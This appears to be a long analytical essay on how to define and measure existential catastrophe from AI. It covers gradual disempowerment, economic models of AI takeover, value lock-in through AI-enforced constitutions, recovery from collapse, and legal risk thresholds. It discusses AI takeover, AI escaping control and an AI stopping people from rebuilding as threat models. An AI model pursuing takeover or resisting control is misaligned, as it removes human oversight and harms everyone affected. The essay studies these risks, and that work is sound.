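People could also lose control without any AI seizing it, a process often called gradual disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner describe the economic pressure behind it. A firm that lets AI make its decisions cuts costs and wins customers. Competitors that would rather keep people in charge must follow or lose business. The pressure to hand decisions to AI is perhaps greatest in war, where waiting for a human to approve each strike slows a weapon's reactions and an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator.

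In their model, the economic benefits depend on this transfer of power, because slow human judgement holds back growth as long as people make the important decisions. Growth can accelerate dramatically only once AI takes over management, politics and military command as well. They treat the handover as irreversible, because machines' abilities would keep growing much faster than ours.

A definition of catastrophe based on single events can miss such a process. Suppose people hand over a few more decisions to AI each year, and each year's handover makes the future 5% less valuable than if they had stopped the year before. No single year destroys close to half of the future's value, but after 45 years about 90% of it is gone. Greaves's test would count the 45 years together as an existential catastrophe, but not any individual year. Forecasting questions have a similar problem, since asking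 whether AI will take over by a certain date requires the takeover to have a date.

People could also lose influence over the future without it losing much value. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, AI has taken over completely, but its goals match human flourishing and it keeps correcting those goals. If that future is close to the best feasible one, its loss fraction is near zero, yet a forecaster who counts every loss of human control as doom would group it with the worst outcomes. But people may value running their own affairs for its own sake, and Growiec and Prettner list the loss of agency and purpose among the dangers of an automated world. Anyone who shares that concern should assign some loss to the handover even if the AI governs well.

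### An economic model of failure

Growiec and Prettner go on to measure how bad different failures would be. They assume that doom requires AI that can outperform people at every economically valuable task to arrive (with probability *p*₁) and take over (*p*₂). It must then either be misaligned from the start (*p*₃) or start out aligned but fail to correct its goals when circumstances change (*p*₄). This gives

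p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The failures themselves come in five forms:

| Failure | What goes wrong | When people die out |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores people | It spends the resources they need on something else | Immediately |
| Goal too narrow | It leaves out something vital, such as oxygen or fresh water | Immediately, or once technology allows the AI to do without it |
| Goal too wide | It includes something lethal, such as an irresistible drug or a self-replicating machine | Immediately or later |
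| Side effects of growth | The risk of disaster rises as the economy grows | At an unpredictable time |
| AI stops working | People can't run the machines that keep them alive | Perhaps never, if they manage to rebuild |

The narrow goal comes directly from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. To compare scenarios, the model adds up people's utility from consumption over time, gives later years less weight, and sets utility to zero after extinction. The failures therefore differ mainly in when extinction happens.

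Growiec and Prettner's main result is that society should accept almost no risk of extinction from AI. They consider a case in which AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and each year counts for 3% less than the one before. With the risk aversion they consider realistic, a planner should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. With lower risk aversion, the limit is 45%, but the planner would still give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

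The two limits differ so much because of the shape of the utility function. In the less risk-averse case, utility is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper bound. In the more risk-averse case, it is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, so it can never exceed 1. The published results are consistent with *C* starting at about 47,000. At that level, even infinite wealth would raise utility by only about 0.002%, so hardly any risk is worth taking for it.

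That starting point looks far too high. A person who spends $47,000 a year would start there only if one dollar a year were enough to live on. If people start at 100 times subsistence, the same formulas give an acceptable risk of about 0.5%, and starting at 10 times gives about 5.5%. Both are low compared with many published estimates of the risk, so there is still a case for caution, but the figure of one in 100,000 depends on the starting value.

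Discounting has an equally large effect on how bad each failure is. With the more risk-averse utility function, immediate extinction loses all of the value, but extinction 100 years after the takeover loses only about 5%, because the model gives little weight to later years. Both outcomes count fully towards p(doom), although immediate extinction is about 20 times as bad in the model.

On the same scale, most partial failures would count as almost no loss. Suppose a takeover spared everyone but permanently cut their consumption by 99%, from 47,000 times subsistence to 470 times. Utility would fall by only 0.2% under the more risk-averse function and by 43% under the logarithmic one.

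## Permanent lock-in of mediocre values

Even if AI does exactly what people ask, the future could fall far short of what was possible, because obedient AI serves whatever values people have. In one hypothetical world, some decades after such AI arrives, war and poverty have ended, medicine has cured most diseases, and nearly everyone is content. But its founding charter treats every digital mind as property and bans several kinds of experience as unnatural. The charter also gives most of the reachable galaxies to a few thousand early investors, who leave them empty. The AI systems that enforce the charter will never let anyone amend it.

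MacAskill and Moorhouse raise all of these possible mistakes in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays. Digital minds may come to vastly outnumber biological ones, so their treatment could matter more than anything else about such a world. The loss would be large even if they didn't suffer, as long as they were much worse off than they could have been. Giving them full rights could also go wrong, because they would soon hold most of the votes. That would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important.

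There is no safe way to divide space either. If the first to arrive keep what they find, a handful of people may end up with almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, much of it may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the cosmos untouched, which other people would see as wasting nearly all its potential.

People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. The main theories of wellbeing have similar practical implications today, because health, money and education improve lives under all of them. A civilisation that can design minds would have to choose between the theories. It could create beings in constant bliss who know nothing and love nobody, or beings who achieve a great deal and enjoy little of it. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would think the first option lost almost everything of value,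 even though someone who thinks only experience matters would choose it.

The inhabitants of such a world might never notice its moral flaws. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that many moral outlooks imply that today's world is also a catastrophe, for different reasons. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, while cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

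### Stagnation, flawed realisation, or neither

Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe do not fit the charter world well. If the charter also stopped technology from ever reaching maturity, the world would count as permanent stagnation, however happy its people were. If technology does mature, the only class left is flawed realisation, which requires a flaw that is both irremediable and dismal. The charter makes the flaw irremediable. A world that achieves 2% of the possible value is surely dismal by Bostrom's standard, but one that achieves 40% probably is not. Of two equally good worlds, the one with less advanced technology could therefore count as a catastrophe when the other would not.

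The mediocre lock-in in the six-future example has a value of 0.4 and a probability of 35%. Its permanent 60% loss counts the same as extinction if the threshold for catastrophe is a 50% loss, but isn't a catastrophe at all if the threshold is 90%. In an expected-loss calculation, it counts as a loss of 0.6. The table compares three invented projects, each of which moves probability from a bad outcome to the near-best future.

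| Project | Fall in the chance of losing at least 90% | Fall in the chance of losing at least 50% | Fall in expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut takeover from 10% to 2% | 8 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| Cut takeover from 10% to 6% | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Cut mediocre lock-in from 35% to 25% | 0 points | 10 points | 6 points |

The lock-in project ranks second of the three by expected value. It looks worthless if the threshold for catastrophe is a 90% loss, but it looks like the best of the three if the threshold is 50%, because a 60% loss then counts the same as a total loss.

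### How many things have to go right

A value of 0.4 may be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because one factor scores 0.03. Similarly, severe depression or chronic pain can ruin a person's life even when everything else is going well.

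In their simplest model, each factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so every added factor halves the average product. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034.

These scores become loss fractions once we divide them by a benchmark. Using the 99.99th-percentile future, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do elsewhere in the series, gives the following results:

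| Number of factors | Average value, as a share of the benchmark | Chance of losing at least 50% | Chance of losing at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 84% | 33% |
| 3 | 14% | 96% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 99% | 86% |

If five factors matter, most disappointing futures count as catastrophes even when the threshold is a loss of 90% of the value. That would support Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that most lock-ins destroy more than 90%.

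The results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. They may be correlated, since a wise society might get most of them right and a foolish one most of them wrong. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth 17% of the benchmark instead of 5%. If value were the mean of the factors rather than their product, the average future would be worth more than half the benchmark. The model shows how a future could be good in most respects and still lose nearly all its potential value, but nobody knows how many factors there are or how closely they are linked.

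MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for moral theories on which a near-best future would be easy to reach, and find few. If value has no upper limit, reaching a near-best future requires putting nearly all reachable resources to nearly the best use. An upper limit helps only if the theory applies it in a particular way. For example, suppose a theory limits good and bad separately but symmetrically, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the limit on goodness. If a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable star systems and only one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad, that still amounts to a whole star system's worth of bad, which is enough to cancel half of the possible value.

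A theory that subtracts the bad from the good *before* applying the limit would rate the same civilisation as almost perfect. But it also implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, are no better than extinction, and that adding one happy solar system makes this a mostly great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse count this against the theory. It is strange, but so is the idea that one bad star system could halve the value of ten billion trillion good ones. Their survey may be better evidence against upper limits in general than for the claim that good futures are hard to reach.

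### Could reflection or trade close the gap?

People might reach a narrow target if they aimed at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers whether they would aim at it. This would happen most simply if most people with power arrived at the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it.

The fact that people already agree about a lot is only weak evidence that they will converge. They agree on health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any goal. They also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And no one has reflected for very long, so people's views may not have had time to diverge. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whichever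 way they go, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will put them far apart.

Advanced AI could let each person simulate millions of years of reflection on their own values. It could also correct factual mistakes, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. Longer reflection might drive people's values apart, while correcting mistakes would bring them together, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Many people might not want to reflect at all, or might choose AI advisers that share their religion or politics.

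If objective moral facts exist, agreement would be more likely, but people could still ignore them or avoid learning them, especially if the truth turned out to be very alien. Without such facts, it is unclear why people who start with different values should come to agree. Even two committed utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

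The economic argument for convergence was that very rich people would run out of things to buy for themselves and so spend most of their money on doing good. So far, there is little sign of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people want a happy society in the Milky Way, while a small minority are total utilitarians who want to fill the other galaxies. Both groups can have nearly everything they want. Groups can also combine their aims. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom can create beings that have both.

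But trade does little for groups that all want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand had an unlimited desire to use resources well, such people might make up one in a hundred of everyone with unlimited wants, since most people's wants are easier to satisfy. If that gave them 1% of the galaxies and the rest produced nothing of value, 99% of the potential value would still be lost.

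Threats could make trade harmful. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If people spent 2% of all resources on carrying out such threats, and suffering counted ten times as heavily as an equal amount of good, this would lose 20% of the possible value. Trade can also fail because a majority bans what a minority values most, or because so few people hold power that none of them has the right view.

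After weighing these arguments, MacAskill expects the average surviving future to achieve 5–10% of the best feasible value. His estimate was originally below 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments, then lowered it slightly after studying them. The estimate is a judgement based on conflicting arguments whose strength nobody has measured.

### How AI could make values last

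Reflection and trade take time, and a lock-in could stop them early. Until now, nobody has been able to fix a society's values permanently. Rulers die, their successors think differently, institutions change, and rivals invade. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles.

Part of the argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to having far fewer realistic possibilities. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, a society that could only ever alternate between two forms of government would be locked in.

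Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could take four steps:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Put the AGI in charge of enforcement, and design all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places.
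4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that AI systems which have learned and changed since then still have the same goals.

The last step is like being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Exact copies also let the government correct errors. Suppose that between checks, each copy has an independent 1% chance of being damaged at a given location, and the government restores whatever most copies agree on. The restored version is then wrong at that location at most 0.03% of the time with three copies, and at most 0.001% with five. Repairing every copy at each check stops errors from accumulating. However, the copies would also preserve any mistake made in the first step.

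A ruler could also live on by uploading his mind. Forethought imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need police, because they could design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, parents could give their children exactly the moral views that happen to be popular at the time, and believers could edit their own minds so that no evidence would shake their faith.

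Values could also become permanent without a world government. Two rival powers could sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it, provided each side can inspect the systems. In space, the first owners of a star system might keep it forever if defending it is much easier than conquering it. But attackers have eventually found ways round strong defences such as castles, so this would require defence to keep its advantage even after technology stops improving. The race to claim star systems could start early, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast probes throughout the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time.

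A regime could become permanent in stages. If it can hold power for 10 years, it may use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it becomes permanent depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or over 10,000 years, but only about a 2% chance of lasting a trillion years. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

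### Is AI already narrowing what people think?

Chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from the next round of training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this loop could make a population more and more confident in beliefs it already has, including false ones.

In the paper's mathematical model, users and a chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements and tells the chatbot their current estimate and how confident they are. The chatbot combines these reports and sends back an answer. Users treat this answer as independent evidence, but it is partly based on their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

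Let *n* be the number of users, *λ*₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each user's stated confidence, and *λ*₂ the weight users give to the chatbot's. Each pass from the users to the chatbot and back multiplies the recycled confidence by *nλ*₁*λ*₂. If that product is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors never fade and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

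That condition seems very weak because it assumes the chatbot adds up its users' confidence. If the chatbot instead gives each of 100 users a hundredth of full weight, so that together they count as one person, the group locks in only if users trust the chatbot more than themselves. The wrong answer it locks in might also be only slightly wrong.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The copies started with opinions from Reddit on four topics, including whether the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring sooner. In each round they consulted an "expert", which was the same model summarising the group's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies had instructions about how far to trust the expert and never saw new evidence, so real people might behave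 quite differently.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers extracted over five million concepts, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be.

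| Test | Result for moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over time, GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend when a new model version arrived | Downward at all three dates |
| Effect of new versions on the most active 1% of users | Downward, but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07) |

The hypothesis predicts the downward turns, because new versions were trained on more recent human data. But the researchers don't know why the turns happened, and they call the evidence early-stage. The cause might instead be that new versions attract different kinds of questions. The concepts in people's messages are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since someone who asks ten questions about Islam could be a believer, a critic or a student writing an essay.

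This is far from civilisational lock-in. WildChat covers one year, and nothing enforced its users' views. They could talk to other people, switch to another company's chatbot or stop using AI. A narrower range of opinions would matter much more if people were about to make a permanent decision, such as how to divide up outer space, because fewer moral views would have anyone to bargain for them.

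### Would the effects last?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls the claim about stability one of the weakest parts of his case and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The usual objection to lock-in is that the effects of nearly everything people have done have faded over time, and that extinction is the exception. Forethought replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but whether ours does end depends on AI removing the causes of change, including death, competition and new technology. MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this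 century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowerment.

Someone who denies that anything except extinction has lasting influence also can't use the usual long-term argument against AI takeover. The AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own, so calling takeover a long-term loss means judging that civilisation to be worse than ours. Anyone who can judge that should be able to say something about whether the future would be better under American or Chinese leadership. A critic could plausibly answer that human societies resemble one another far more than they resemble anything AI would build, but human-run futures could still differ greatly in value.

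The expected loss from a mediocre regime depends heavily on how likely the regime is to last. If the loss would be 60% were the regime certain to last, but it has only a 2% chance of lasting and a near-best future follows if it falls early, the expected loss is about 1.2%.

Fixed goals may also fail to produce fixed results, because an AI's understanding of the world will change. Suppose a constitution written with only biological humans in mind guarantees humane treatment for every person. A century later, the AI that enforces it has to decide whether a digital mind is a person and whether deleting a copy of one is murder. Reloading the original AI may not help, since it never considered the question and its answer might depend on how someone describes the case.

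This is a good objection to the idea of a frozen society, but *AGI and Lock-in* requires only that the range of outcomes shrinks. The objection also affects how we should count the loss. If there is a 30% chance that the AI protects digital minds, leading to a future worth 0.9, and a 70% chance that it doesn't, leading to one worth 0.2, the expected loss is 59%. A lock-in certain to be worth 0.4 has almost the same expected loss, 60%, but the chance of losing at least half the value is 100% instead of 70%.

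### Who can say which values are mediocre?

MacAskill thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so it may seem presumptuous to call any set of values mediocre. We can't use history as a neutral test, because we judge past societies by the values we inherited from them, and so naturally they seem to have been improving. Someone with other values might judge the change differently. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the United States would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian might see the smaller actual population as an enormous loss.

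Even without knowing which values are best, we can worry that people will lock in the wrong ones too early. But refusing to lock in decent values is also risky, because a fascist regime might take over later. Suppose one option locks in a future worth 0.4. The other keeps the future open, with a 35% chance of a near-best future worth 1, a 25% chance of one worth 0.4, and a 40% chance of one worth 0.1.

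| Measure | Lock in now | Stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Chance of losing at least 50% | 100% | 65% |
| Expected value lost | 60% | 51% |

If catastrophe is defined as losing at least 90% of possible value, permanent mediocrity counts as safe, and anyone who only wanted to avoid catastrophe would choose it. Leaving values open has a slightly higher expected value. But if the chance of a near-best future were below 25% and the worst futures were correspondingly more likely, locking in mediocre values would have the higher expected value.

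## Disasters from which the world can recover

A war can kill most people alive and still have no permanent effect, unlike a mediocre lock-in, which can last forever without killing anyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, but Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second. He expected most people to think the opposite.

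Parfit's reason was the loss of future lives. In David Thorstad's retelling in *High risk, low reward*, the first war would be a great tragedy from which recovery would take centuries, while the second would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. At today's population, the first war would kill about 8 billion people and the second about 80 million more, so someone who counts only people who exist now will think Parfit was wrong.

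Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), replacing his 99% death toll with 80%. Less than a quarter of respondents thought the difference between 80% of people dying and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. More than three quarters thought so when told that survivors would go on to build a wonderful future.

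Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires extinction or a permanent loss of potential. A war that kills 99% of people causes neither if the survivors recover, so it adds nothing to the probability of existential catastrophe. Expected value lost includes the deaths and suffering of the war itself, the chance that recovery fails, and the chance that people recover but end up on a worse path.

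### The arithmetic of recovery

In the invented example with six futures, the disaster followed by recovery has a probability of 10% and a value of 0.95. It contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the expected value lost, or half a percentage point. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that recovery fails completely and the future is worthless. The contribution becomes

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.0145

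This is nearly three times as large, and failed recoveries account for more than two thirds of it. The chance of losing at least 90% of the value also rises, from 15% to 16%. A forecaster who looks only at the worst outcomes would therefore notice the failed recoveries but miss the harm done by disasters that people recover from.

The value of 0.95 is also generous. It means that the survivors of a disaster go on to an almost ideal future, while the example's other futures are worth only 0.51 on average, so the disaster would raise expected value. It makes more sense to assume that survivors face the same mixture of prospects as everyone else, but with each future worth 5% less. Preventing the disaster then saves about 0.26 percentage points of expected value if recovery is certain, and about 0.75 points if recovery has a 10% chance of failing.

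The loss from a temporary disaster also depends on how long the future would otherwise have lasted. Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. We can use this model to calculate the share of that value lost if a disaster makes the next five centuries worthless but changes nothing afterwards.

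| Risk of extinction per century | Expected value of the future | Share lost if five centuries are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 centuries' worth | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99 centuries' worth | 5% |
| 20% | 4 centuries' worth | 67% |

Thorstad himself argues against the belief that a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk astronomically important. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value, because later centuries stay as dangerous as before. Someone who expects a 20% risk of extinction every century should also worry a lot about recoverable disasters, since humanity may not have much future left after it recovers.

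Pessimists usually reply that the risk will not stay high. On the *time of perils* hypothesis, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity faces a few dangerous centuries and becomes much safer if it survives them. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this. If the hypothesis is true, five lost centuries hardly matter in themselves, but a collapse could make people go through the dangerous period again. Suppose the risk will be 20% a century for two more centuries and 0.1% a century after that. If a collapse extends the dangerous period from two centuries to four, the future loses about 36% of its expected value, even though people rebuild everything they had.

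### How likely is recovery?

The odds of recovery determine whether a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test. If recovery preserves 95% of the future's expected value and failure to recover preserves none, a collapse destroys more than half of the expected value when the chance of failure is above 47%, and more than 90% when it is above about 89%.

Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of its population in the fourteenth century. A genetic study published in *Science* in 2023 estimated that our ancestors survived for over 100,000 years with only about 1,280 breeding individuals, starting around 930,000 years ago, though other geneticists dispute the method.

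Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020) is probably the most detailed attempt to estimate the risk of extinction after a collapse. Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and thought extinction within about a generation was unlikely after any of them, though less confidently as the death toll rose. Even the worst case would leave about 800,000 people in many separate groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct.

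There is less evidence about whether survivors would rebuild farming and industry than about whether anyone would survive. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors who lost it would probably invent it again. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so we can't tell whether it was likely to happen eventually or was a lucky accident. Survivors would have books, machines and scrap metal to work with, but people have already burned much of the coal that is easiest to reach. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thinks recovery is likely, but gives the loss of this coal as a reason to leave some of the rest in the ground.

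The historical record is also biased. We can only study our past because humanity survived, so we would find that it survived every disaster whether or not survival was likely. In addition, no past collapse was global or happened to people who relied on electricity and imported food.

An AI disaster might be harder to recover from than a pandemic or a nuclear winter. Those eventually end, but an AI system that causes a disaster could still be running afterwards, and if it were trying to keep control, it could stop people from rebuilding. On the other hand, if the disaster came from one faulty system that people managed to shut down, factories and farms might be intact and recovery could take months. The chance of recovery may be close to zero in the first case and close to 100% in the second, so a single figure for all AI disasters isn't much use.

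### Vast but temporary harm

A disaster that ends completely can still be as bad as extinction. Greaves imagines a case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering", in which a powerful sadist in the twenty-first century creates more people than the total number we should expect to live after 2200, and tortures them all for their whole lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 things are back to normal.

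If the suffering is as bad as the later lives are good, it cancels out their value. On a scale where the later future is worth 1, the total is 0, so the loss is the same as if humanity had gone extinct at once. This is an existential catastrophe under a definition based only on expected value, but it may not be under one that requires permanent loss, because the people of 2200 still have the same future ahead of them as they would have had without the disaster.

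"Permanent" can mean two things in this case. If we keep measuring the value of the future from the 2020s onwards, the loss is permanent, because nothing later can undo the torture. If we measure from each new date onwards, the loss disappears in 2200. Only the second meaning excludes the case. Greaves is willing to exclude it, since it is unrealistic and the catastrophes that people worry about lower wellbeing across the whole of the future. That is a reasonable way to direct attention, but a calculation of expected value lost should still include the suffering, because the loss would be complete, even though its probability may be tiny.

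A disaster that looks permanent can also turn out to be temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an unlikely escape from a dictatorship an *existential eucatastrophe*. In Greaves's version of the concept, the gain in expected value must be at least comparable to the expected value the future already had.

Most recoveries from a collapse would not greatly increase the expected value of the future. Suppose that after a collapse there is a 90% chance of a recovery that makes the future worth 80 units, and that the future is otherwise worthless. The expected value is then 72. Because recovery was already likely, it raises the expected value by only 11%, to 80. Failure to recover would lower it to zero, which would be an existential catastrophe. If the chance of recovery were only 1%, the expected value after the collapse would be 0.8, and recovery would multiply it a hundredfold.

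When good and bad outcomes are about equally likely, reducing the risk of the bad one is the same as increasing the chance of the good one. Greaves therefore doubts Cotton-Barratt and Ord's suggestion that general preparation has a special connection with eucatastrophe. For example, storing food and seeds helps people get through a disaster, which we could equally describe as raising the odds of a good future or lowering the odds of a bad one.

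Greaves lists some possible eucatastrophes from the past, including the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence and the Industrial Revolution. Future ones might be the successful settlement of space or well-aligned advanced AI. Greaves considers it an open question whether anyone can do much to bring such events about.

### What laws and companies call a catastrophe

Legislators and companies use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. Nearly all of the harms below would leave humanity's prospects almost unchanged.

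| Document | Term | Amount of harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Systemic risk | No figure |
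| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Severe harm | No figure |

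The two state laws also limit which causes of harm count. SB 53 counts harm only if the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. New York's version covered similar weapons and crimes committed by a model without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled on California's law.

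The EU code names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but the code has firm rules for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious security breach and ten days to report even a single death.

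OpenAI's framework comes closest to using recovery as a criterion. OpenAI tracks a risk only if its severe harms would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. This condition is much weaker than permanence in Bostrom's sense, since thousands of sudden deaths would meet it.

A company's threshold also matters less if the company doesn't have to act when a model crosses it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

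California's threshold for a catastrophe is 50 casualties, or about one person in 160 million, while the threshold in the forecasting tournament described earlier was one in ten. Reporting only the probability of crossing California's threshold could badly mislead someone who cares about the size of the harm. Suppose one AI system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. By California's definition, the first is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the expected death toll is six for the first and about 80 million for the second.

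Legislators still have good reasons to set a low threshold. A court can count 50 casualties, but it can't establish that humanity has lost most of its potential. Governments also have duties to their citizens that don't depend on the distant future. And a rule that applied only after an irreversible disaster would come too late to be enforced. SB 53 requires companies to report some events in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

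### Probability against severity

Someone who wants to limit both small and large disasters can set a different maximum acceptable probability for each level of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call such a limit a *risk threshold*. They contrast it with a *capability threshold*, which is based on what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with making a biological weapon.

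Risk thresholds address what people ultimately care about, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probabilities for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level without further safeguards, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds to make decisions. As estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly.

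Other industries have used such limits for decades. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors and chemical plants often draw an *exceedance curve*, which gives the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least *N* people, for every value of *N*. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick argued in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* that a single number can't convey a risk, which takes at least a whole curve.

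This curve is the same kind as the plot of the probability of catastrophe against the threshold, with deaths in place of lost value. The area under it is the expected number of deaths per year. A regulator can draw a line across the graph and require the whole curve to stay below it.

A steeper line reflects a stronger aversion to large disasters. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often draw a line through this point that makes the limit ten times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites make the limit a hundred times stricter for the same rise.

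| Deaths | Yearly limit, British point extended | Yearly limit, Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

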